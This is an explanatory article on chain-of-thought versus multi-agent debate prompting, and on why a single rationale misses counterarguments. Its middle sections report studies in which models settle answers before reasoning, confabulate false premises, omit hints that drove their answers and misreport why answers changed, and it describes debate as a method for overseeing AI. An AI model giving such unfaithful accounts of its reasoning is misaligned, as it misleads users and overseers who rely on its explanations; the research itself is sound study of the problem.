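# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Multi-Party Debate Prompting: When a Single Line of Reasoning Misses Counterarguments

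## What are chain-of-thought prompting and debate prompting?

Chain-of-thought prompting and debate prompting are two ways of asking a question of a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, one model writes out a single line of reasoning, step by step, before giving its answer. In debate prompting, several copies of a model, or several different models, work on the same question, read one another's arguments, and revise their own or rebut the others' before a final answer is given. CoT prompting dates from 2022. Debate between AI systems began as a 2018 proposal for supervising very capable machines, and researchers turned it into a prompting method for language models in 2023.

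Both methods exploit the way a language model produces text. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the prompt (the text the user supplied) plus everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a question $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product in which every factor depends on the earlier tokens:

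$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(t_k \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*. A model that answers directly draws its answer $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, while a model that reasons first draws a chain of thought $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$ and then an answer from $p(y \mid x, z)$. Debate prompting also changes the text that the answer depends on, but some of that text comes from another agent, which may be instructed to disagree.

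### Reasoning in one line

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced CoT prompting at Google in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). For most of their maths tests, they put eight problems with step-by-step solutions before the new one. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B model solved 17.9% of the questions when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included steps.

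When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. It was also about the same when the model replaced the steps with a row of dots, which added tokens but no reasoning. So the gain came from what the steps contained and from writing them before the answer. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that had led another Google model, LaMDA, to correct GSM8K answers, and found the logic and arithmetic sound in all but two. For a word problem, a rationale (the written reasoning that accompanies an answer) needs little more than sound steps. For a policy question, it should also cover the opposing arguments, which it can leave out even when every step is sound.

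Chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and raised an OpenAI model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Their procedure calls the model twice. The first call collects the reasoning. The second call pastes the question and that reasoning into a new prompt, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and lets the model finish the sentence. Because the second prompt includes the model's own reasoning, any gap in that reasoning carries over.

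In everyday use a CoT prompt can be as short as this:

> Work through the question step by step. Put your answer on the last line.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled results from more than 100 papers, ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting brought strong gains mainly in maths and logic. The instruction to think step by step also matters less than it used to, because reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that giving such models the instruction brought marginal gains and took 20 to 80% more time. Their traces still have the same form as a chain-of-thought response, in which one author follows one line of reasoning and gives the answer at the end.

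A single chain can also go wrong by chance, since the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this randomness in a method called self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, the method returns the $a$ that maximises $\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, a majority vote over $m$ chains. This should work if mistaken chains tend to reach different wrong answers, since correct chains all reach the same one. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

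Self-consistency needs questions whose answers one can count, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For a comparison with debate, it matters more that no chain responds to another. If 30 chains out of 40 favour a policy and ten oppose it, the vote returns "yes" and discards whatever the ten found against it.

### Debate among peers

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, let the chains meet. Each participant in a debate is an agent: one model instance with its own prompt and its own turns. The agents can all be copies of the same model, and in most of the experiments of Du and colleagues they were. In round one every agent answers the question independently. The software then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, which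 makes round two, a round being one pass in which every agent speaks once. Further rounds repeat the exchange. A prompt for the later rounds might read:

> Here is how the other participants answered the question. Compare their reasoning with yours, correct any mistakes you find, and give your current answer.

This is peer-revision debate because no agent has a side to defend. Li and colleagues call it "interactive debate" and describe an agent's answer in each new round as a draw from $p(y \mid x, \text{the others' last answers})$. In their version, an additional aggregator agent returns the most common answer at the end.

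In an example of this exchange from Du and colleagues, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The second found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. In round two, the first agent adopted the correct number of rubies but still misread the clue about emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it accepted 595. The second agent did not have to make a separate case for its answer, because its working was already in the first agent's prompt.

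Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, because adding more of either takes more computation. They found that the agents were rather "agreeable" and usually reached consensus, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. They also warn that the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### Debate with sides and a judge

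The other kind of debate comes from work on supervising AI systems, rather than on improving a chatbot's answers. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, proposed a game for training an AI system to give honest answers to questions that a person cannot check. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, each aiming only to win. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

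Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each turn tells the judge something they would not have thought to ask. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in a given setting as a matter for experiment.

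Later descriptions of the 2018 design often omit two of its features. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force any agent to defend a false answer. Debate is also mainly a training method, and the trained system can answer without debating. Irving and colleagues did fix the sides in their own small experiment, with one honest agent and one liar, because a win for the honest agent against any liar would show that honesty is the better strategy. Assigned-side debate uses fixed sides like these. Agents are prompted to defend opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the arguments and picks an answer.

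Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, made a prompting method out of this arrangement. An affirmative agent answers the question. A negative agent reads that answer under an instruction to disagree with it and to supply reasons and an answer of its own. After each round the judge, here a language model too, decides whether a correct solution is on the table. If so, the debate stops. If the debate reaches its limit of three rounds without one, the judge extracts the best answer it can from the transcript. Prompts for the three parts might run:

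> *For the first agent:* Answer the question and defend your answer.
>
> *For the second agent:* You disagree with the answer you have just read. Explain what is wrong with it and give a better one.
>
> *For the judge:* Read both sides. Decide which answer the arguments support, and say why.

Liang and colleagues asked a model how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model divided the circumferences and answered three. When asked to reflect on its answer, it declared the formula correct and repeated three. In the debate, the negative agent objected that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, and the judge accepted its answer of four, which is correct.

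Li and colleagues call this family "adversarial debate", and their notation makes the contrast with peer revision explicit. The negative agent draws its first answer from $p(y \mid x, \text{the affirmative answer})$, so it sees the opposing case before writing its own. In a peer-revision debate, every agent starts from the question alone, which makes the first answers independent. But if those answers all happen to be the same, no agent is assigned to challenge them.

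### Producing an answer and judging one

Whether a debate uses peer revision or assigned sides does not determine its purpose. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes two purposes. In debate for answer generation, models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint answer. In debate for oversight, a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that the judge might be unable to produce or verify alone. Du and colleagues aimed to improve answers, as did Liang and colleagues, even though the latter's method has a judge and two opposed sides. Irving and colleagues aimed at oversight.

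How to judge a debate depends on its purpose. A debate meant to produce answers has to do better than the same model working alone, preferably at the same cost. A debate meant for oversight has to help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could without it, or with consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed. The same debate can fail the first test and pass the second. If a model already answers a question correctly on its own, debate can't improve its accuracy on that question, but it may greatly improve the accuracy of a person who doesn't know the answer.

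### An invented example

Take a question with no answer key: should a town of 40,000 close its centre to cars? The town and both pieces of reasoning about it are invented. A CoT prompt might produce this:

> Traffic causes most of the air pollution in the centre, so removing cars would make the air cleaner. There would also be fewer collisions, and parents would worry less about children walking to school. People on foot stop at more shops than people driving past, so shops should get more visitors and sell more. The town should therefore close its centre to cars.

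Each step in the rationale for the car-free centre is reasonable and leads to the next, but every step favours yes. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects a model's tendency to side with its user, lists "One-Sidedness" among the faults it finds in reasoning about dilemmas. One-sided reasoning gives only the advantages of the chosen option, or only the drawbacks of the rejected one, as if there were no dilemma. This rationale is one-sided because it supports its answer without mentioning the main objections.

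A second agent then receives that text, with instructions to argue for keeping the centre open to cars. It argues that some disabled residents cannot walk from a car park at the edge of town to the pharmacy in the middle, and that delivery vans have to stop at the front of the many shops with no rear entrance. It also disputes the first text's premises. It argues that the cars will move to the ring road, which runs past a primary school, so the air there will get dirtier as the air in the centre gets cleaner. It adds that the evidence on takings comes from shopping streets in big cities with trams, while this town has a supermarket with free parking two miles out.

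In its reply, the first agent concedes the points about access and deliveries, and proposes permits for disabled drivers and letting vans in until ten in the morning. It has no good answer on displaced traffic, so it suggests a six-month trial with traffic counts on the ring road. It drops the claim about takings. Its argument that there would be fewer collisions in the centre still stands, because the second agent never attacked it. A judge who still says yes is now approving a trial closure with exemptions instead of the original plan, and can name what would count against it.

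The debate was incomplete too, since neither agent mentioned the cost of enforcement, the bus timetable or how a fire engine would get through. In a peer-revision debate among three agents that all began with yes, the deliveries might never have come up either.

### Comprehensiveness and robustness

We can compare the two outputs in this example in two ways. The first is comprehensiveness, or which objections each one includes. We can measure it by counterargument coverage, the share of distinct objections on a reference list that a text states. If a transport planner had listed eight serious objections to the closure, including the four that the second agent raised, the chain of thought would cover none of the eight and the debate would cover four.

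Robustness concerns whether the answer withstands errors and misleading influence. Suppose the prompt had falsely stated that a council survey found hardly anyone drives into the centre. A chain of thought might reason from this claim. In a debate, an opponent might challenge it, or might repeat it until the first agent, and then the judge, accepted it as true.

A debate can reach a reliable verdict while covering very few of the possible arguments. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, good play follows a single line of argument. The holiday debate never gets to Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, and it doesn't need to if the passport decides the matter. A debate can also raise objections that don't change the answer. Qian ran debates on 50 opinion questions and varied the tone of the instructions from turn to turn. Under friendly instructions, 71 to 96% of replies reported strong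 agreement with the other agent, depending on the mix of models, compared with 10 to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet in 92 to 97% of cases, the agents ended the debate with the same option they started with. Since opinion questions have no correct option, these figures don't show whether the agents weighed the objections or ignored them.

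## Why does a single rationale leave out the case against its own answer?

The invented rationale for a car-free town centre listed cleaner air, safer streets and busier shops, but no objections. This is partly because the prompt asks for steps that lead to an answer, and an objection isn't one of them. The model may also have leaned towards yes before it wrote anything, then written reasons that fitted. Researchers have tested for such a lean by comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning, reading and altering its internal activity, and giving it evidence against its own guess. They have found it in most of the models they examined, though it is weaker when a model has to work out an answer than when it can recall one.

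### How an early belief shapes the rationale

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat this lean as a form of confirmation bias, the human tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that fit what one already believes. Like Li and colleagues, they split chain of thought into two stages, a rationale $R$ for the question $Q$ and then an answer $A$:

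$$P(A,R \mid Q)=P(A \mid Q,R)\,P(R \mid Q)$$

They then add the model's prior belief $B$ to each stage:

$$P(A,R \mid Q,B)=P(A \mid Q,R,B)\,P(R \mid Q,B)$$

A model's belief can affect both what goes into the rationale, through $P(R \mid Q,B)$, and how much the rationale counts when the model picks its answer, through $P(A \mid Q,R,B)$. So a model could write down a good objection and still answer as if it weren't there.

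Nobody can observe $B$ directly. Wan and colleagues estimate it by scoring every answer option without any reasoning. If option $A_i$ is $T$ tokens long, they average the log probabilities that the model gives to those tokens, and a softmax function turns the averages into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(A_i \mid Q)=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_{i,t} \mid a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t-1},Q)\right)$$

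For the strength of the belief they use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, scaled to run from 0 to 1 for a question with $n$ options:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A_i \mid Q)\log P(A_i \mid Q)$$

Low entropy means a strong belief. If a model gives one of five options 92% and the other four 2% each, the entropy is about 0.24. If it gives them 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the entropy is about 0.96, and the model only slightly favors its top option.

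Wan and colleagues ran three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including sets on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), social situations (SocialIQA) and algebra (AQuA). They analysed Mistral-7B's answers to CommonsenseQA most closely, grouping the questions by entropy and comparing the rationales across groups. When the belief was strong, the rationales were shorter, with a larger share of the text explaining the favoured answer and fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. These rationales also more often supported the answer that the model would have given without reasoning.

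Belief also mattered in the second stage. When the model held a strong belief about a question, the relevance and explicitness of a rationale had less effect on whether it changed the model's answer. Wan and colleagues also had one model answer after reading another model's rationale, using only rationales that contradicted the reading model's own direct answer. When Mistral-7B read OLMo2-7B's rationales on CommonsenseQA, it adopted the answer they supported 83% of the time if its own belief was weak and 51% of the time if it was strong. This setup is close to a peer-revision debate, and the result suggests that showing a model a counterargument is not always enough to change its answer.

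The same account might explain why chain of thought helps with some subjects and not others, since models tend to have strong initial beliefs about what people do with guitars and weak ones about the answer to an algebra problem. Mistral-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 71.1% to 69.0% when it reasoned first, while Llama3-8B's on AQuA rose from 29.1% to 48.0%. Mistral-7B also gained on AQuA, from 21.7% to 34.3%, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. But OLMo2-7B gained 14 points on CommonsenseQA, which should be the set most prone to the bias. Wan and colleagues attribute this to OLMo2-7B's weaker initial beliefs. Their entropy measurements fit that explanation, but they reached it after seeing the result.

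The evidence is also correlational. A question on which a model is confident is often an easy one, with one sensible option and four implausible ones, and a good rationale for it would be short, with little about the implausible options. Grouping questions by entropy can't separate that effect from bias. Showing that an early answer causes the slant in the text would require changing the answer and checking whether the text changes with it.

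### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted the answers of five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families before the models had written any reasoning. The models answered four kinds of two-option questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Cox and colleagues recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. How closely a new question's activations line up with that direction predicts the model's answer.

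On most tasks, the prediction had an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. On logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most, the AUC was lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, as we would expect if the models worked out much of the answer in their written reasoning.

Cox and colleagues then added the "yes" direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one example, a model that had rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi now accepted it, and wrote in its rationale that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a model invents a false premise to support its answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the answer didn't follow from them.

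Confabulation goes further than leaving out an objection, but it also shows the text depending on a favoured answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because Cox and colleagues altered the activations at every token, including those of the final answer, so some of the reversals may come from changing the answer directly. When they tried the method on a reasoning model, they could predict its answers to some extent but could rarely change them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports more success with a narrower choice, whether to call an external tool. In two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that decision was detectable before any visible thinking, and altering the activations could shift it.

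A model doesn't always keep its early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, it changed its answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task, so it usually didn't need the reasoning. But when they replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a planted mistake, every model changed more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Models that didn't need a rationale still followed a bad one, so text written by somebody else can also change an early answer, for better or worse.

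For larger reasoning models, how early the answer forms depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a probe could predict the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and how well another model could infer it from the reasoning written so far. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly call for recall, the probe could identify the answer from near the start, long before the other model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose along with the other model's. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

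They also found that models backtracked or appeared to realise something almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large shift in belief, so a phrase like "wait, that can't be right" usually reflects a real change in belief. A reasoning trace with no such moment is more likely to be an account of an answer the model already had.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found something similar without looking inside the model. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model kept reasoning for an average of 760 tokens after the last change. The 32% is an average over several kinds of task, including choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half the answers changed at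 least once, so reasoning could still matter a good deal there. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, the model's internal commitment to an answer matched the answer's appearance in the text on 61.9% of steps.

A rationale can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints at a particular answer to prompts. The hints shifted the models' answers considerably, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Later researchers repeated the test on reasoning models. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in as few as 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in as few as 39%. In his own tests of open-weight reasoning models, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about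 87.5% of the thinking traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore miss considerations that the model wrote down.

The reasoning still affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three reasoning models, over 45,000 samples, and the insertions reliably changed the answers. But when asked why the answer had changed, the models left out the inserted reasoning more than 90% of the time for the most extreme insertions and gave unrelated explanations instead.

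A rationale can be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer, without being one-sided. A model could pick its answer because of a hint and then write a fair survey of both sides. A one-sided rationale can also be faithful, if the model considered nothing else. The hint studies show that a model can produce a convincing argument for an answer it reached some other way, so a fluent case for yes is weak evidence that the model looked for a case for no. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes models that settle on an answer even without a hint in the prompt, write reasoning that is often sound as far as it goes, and then ignore that reasoning.

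### Seeking and accepting contrary evidence

Asking a model to check its own work tends to fail, Liang and colleagues argue in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, the paper that introduced the debate with a negative agent and a judge. They call the failure "degeneration of thought": once a model has become confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas when it reflects on that answer, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest this happens because the model may have absorbed biases in training, may resist changing its position, and gets no outside feedback.

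In a hand-checked test, GPT-3.5 models reflected on their answers for five rounds and seldom disagreed with their previous response. On 200 arithmetic puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with ordinary prompting, 28.0% with chain of thought and 27.5% with reflection. It also translated a Chinese sentence about destroying an enemy division as "Eat up an enemy division", and repeated the mistake after reflection.

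Liang and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a translation changed. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the change was 19.3 after reflection and 49.7 between the two sides of a debate. This comparison favors debate, because the negative agent was told to disagree and could hardly have repeated the first translation. The low score for reflection is more informative, though it comes from an early 2023 model. Reasoning models now backtrack without being asked, and some of their traces read like an argument between several people.

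Two studies from 2026 test newer models more directly. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason ran in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fitted. Every other triple that matched their guess would fit too, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only a triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would show them it was too narrow.

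In the version for language models, the model states a guess, proposes a triple, hears whether it fits, and repeats this for up to 45 turns. Another model translates each guess into a short computer program, which determines whether the proposed triple is compatible with the guess. Over all games, Jhaveri and colleagues then divide the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones:

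$$\text{I:C}=\frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

Here $I_e$ and $C_e$ are the counts in game $e$, up to the first correct guess. A ratio below 1 means the model mostly tried triples it predicted would fit. Of Wason's 29 participants, the six who got the rule right on their first announcement averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for those who got it wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven set-ups on 80 games each, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with and without their thinking mode. All eleven had ratios below 1. GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.25 and found the rule in 11% of games, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.66 and found it in 73%. In general, models that ran more incompatible tests solved more games. But stronger models may simply do better at both, and thinking mode breaks the pattern:

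| Model | Games solved, thinking off | Games solved, thinking on | I:C ratio, thinking off | I:C ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With thinking on, the longer chain of thought helped each model find the rule in more games, but each model tried to refute its guesses less often. For Qwen3-32B, the share of tests that were incompatible with its current guess fell from one in three to about one in eight. Instructions to think of opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate of the six thinking set-ups from 42% to 56%.

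Testing a triple that fits the guess isn't always a sign of bias, because such a triple can refute the guess if the hidden rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which psychologists also raised against Wason, and reply that the hidden rules in their games are generally broad. The game is therefore a fair test of whether models try to refute a guess that is too narrow, but it is a poor guide to how often they should try.

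In the number game, the model has to find the contrary evidence itself, whereas *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) provides it. *DERELAB* tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable for now but may have to be withdrawn when more is known. In a simplified example, the model is told that heavy blocks are normally on the table and that block A is heavy. If asked whether block A is on the table, it should answer yes. If it then learns that block A is an exception, it should change its answer to no.

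Sadhu and colleagues generated 900 such conversations, using invented words so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. A program worked out the correct answer after every update. Half the difficulty levels aside, there were two kinds of problem: default reasoning, with chains of general rules like the one about blocks, and inheritance reasoning, where things belong to categories and take on their properties. The measure of bias is simple. Among the turns where the model's last answer was yes, Sadhu and colleagues compared its accuracy when the new fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the new fact undermined it. Some results for default reasoning:

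| Model | Accuracy after a supporting fact | Accuracy after an undermining fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini (a reasoning model) | 87.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues evaluated nine models, one of them in two modes, on two kinds of reasoning, for a total of 20 combinations. They couldn't test one combination for significance because GPT-5-mini made no mistakes after supporting facts in inheritance problems, which left a statistic undefined. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the other 19, but its size varied widely. The 17 include Qwen3-32B with thinking on in default reasoning, where the gap was under one percentage point. For most models, the gap was also much smaller in inheritance problems than in default reasoning, and GPT-5.1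 still got 71.2% of inheritance problems right after an undermining fact.

The gap could also arise if the model simply repeats its last answer. Both conditions start from a yes, so such a model would do very well after supporting facts and very badly after undermining ones. The test can't distinguish this inertia from a reluctance to accept contrary evidence, though the result for a user is much the same.

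Some models labelled a fact correctly and then failed to act on it. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the undermining facts as weakening the conclusion, yet gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. To check whether the correct labels reflected real understanding, Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions for six other models. Most of them then became much worse at labelling the facts, with Gemma-4-31B falling from 97.0% to 26.4%. The gap in their answers was about the same or larger, so the evidence for the bias held up better than the evidence that the models understood the facts and ignored them.

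The prompts in *DERELAB* asked only for the answer word, so the models without a thinking mode wrote no rationale. Their results show how models treat contrary facts, but little about how they write. Qwen3-32B is more useful here because it appears in both studies. With thinking on, it looked for contrary evidence less often in the number game, but responded to it far better when *DERELAB* put it in the prompt. This is only one model, and GPT-5-mini's poor result shows that reasoning doesn't always have this effect. But if the pattern holds, a single chain of thought mainly lacks objections, which another agent can provide if it doesn't share the same blind spots.

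### When an omitted objection changes the answer

Leaving out objections does no harm when none could change the answer. In a valid deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion, and adding another premise can't undo it. For example, the answer to the cafeteria problem is 9, and learning the price of the apples wouldn't change that. To verify such an answer, a reader only needs to check each step.

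An answer that rests on weighing considerations behaves differently. As a rough model, give each point in favour of a policy a positive weight $w_i$ and each point against it a positive weight $v_j$. The balance is

$$S=\sum_i w_i-\sum_j v_j$$

and the policy is worth adopting if $S$ is above zero. A one-sided rationale for yes reports only the first sum. That sum is positive whether $S$ is positive or negative, so checking every point in it tells the reader nothing about which way the balance falls. In the case of the town centre, cleaner air is a real benefit even if the traffic displaced to the ring road means that the plan does more harm than good.

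The experiments fit this division fairly well. Chain of thought helped most in algebra and logical deduction, where the early answer was weakest and the final answer depended most on the reasoning steps. It helped least where a model could answer from memory or a hunch. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on unstated facts, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points, and by 7.4 points when Wan and colleagues supplied those facts. For OLMo2-7B, supplying the facts slightly reduced the gain. All of these tests used questions with a known right answer, so applying the results to policy questions is an inference.

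A single chain of thought can also miss an objection in an arithmetic problem. In the rolling-circle puzzle, the chain of thought that arrived at three correctly calculated $6\pi r/2\pi r=3$, where $r$ is the small circle's radius, but it used the wrong distance. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius $4r$, a distance of $8\pi r$, so the answer is $8\pi r/2\pi r=4$. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught the mistake, because the missing objection was to how the problem had been set up, and that takes judgement even when the rest is calculation.

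Getting stuck on one approach can also hurt in harder mathematics. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the tests it had proposed in the number game when told to think in opposites. They then gave it competition problems, telling it whenever an answer was wrong and letting it retry up to five times. It solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, a contest for strong school students, compared with 33% for the same model without the training. On a harder set, the figures were 40% and 30%. Qwen3-32B showed no significant gain, perhaps because it was already solving most of the AIME problems. The retries relied on feedback from someone who knew the right answer, which a model advising the town on its traffic would not get.

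## Does debate bring out more counterarguments?

If a single chain of thought mainly lacks objections, adding an agent whose job is to object seems a natural remedy. Whether it works depends on whether we want objections only to be stated, or also to be answered and to change the conclusion. All three happened in the invented debate about the town centre, where the objections changed the conclusion from a permanent closure to a trial with exemptions.

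An objection can succeed at one of these stages and fail at another. Qian describes a debate between two models that both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, namely that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its position, but kept its answer. A measure that counts only changed answers would miss both objections.

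### Measuring coverage

Counterargument coverage measures only the first stage. For a text $T$ and a reference list $R$ of distinct objections, it is

$$C(T)=\frac{|\{o\in R : T \text{ states } o\}|}{|R|}$$

Suppose a transport planner lists twelve objections to the car-free centre (the numbers here are invented). A fuller version of the single rationale, which includes some drawbacks, covers four of them, and a longer debate covers seven. Coverage is 4/12 (33%) for the rationale and 7/12 (58%) for the debate.

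That gap depends heavily on how the planner wrote the list. Suppose three of the twelve objections concern access for delivery vans, builders' vans and removal lorries. The debate mentions all three, but the rationale mentions only delivery vans. A second planner might treat them as one objection. The list would then have ten entries, of which the debate covers five and the rationale four, so the gap would shrink from 25 points to 10 even though both texts are the same.

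Length matters too. Imagine a text that makes $n$ critical points, each landing at random on one of the $K$ objections in the list. It misses any given objection with probability $(1-1/K)^n$, so its expected coverage is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

With twelve objections, five points cover 35% of them on average and ten points cover 58%. So a single author who made ten points instead of five could produce almost the whole gap in the example without any debate. A fair test would hold length constant or compare the debate with several separate rationales of the same total length.

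Researchers who measure viewpoint coverage build their reference lists in different ways. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval starts from crowd discussions, splits them into single opinions and groups the similar ones. OP-Bench has 60 questions with opinions that people wrote in their own words, and a judge model predicts on a scale of 1 to 5 how well a response represents each person. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this scoring often favors a response with one explicit stance over one that sets out several, which is the opposite of what anyone looking for one-sided rationales would want.

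Some lists of perspectives are very short. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024), which tests search systems, takes its questions from the debate site Kialo, a collection of opinion surveys and a set of contradicting arguments. For questions from the last two sources, it lists only one perspective for and one against, and acknowledges that these may not be exhaustive. A text that gives one reason on each side gets a full score when measured against such a list.

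A list can also include too much. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) warns against treating fringe or harmful positions as just another viewpoint. If the planner's list included the theory that car-free centres are a plot to confine residents, a debate would score higher for raising it, even though doing so would make the debate less useful to the town.

### The arguments that models miss

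*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people with essays by five frontier models on the same questions. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, one from each. The human essays came from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which invited writers each answered a contested question in about 350 words. The human sample has 1,039 essays from 195 debates, a little over five per debate.

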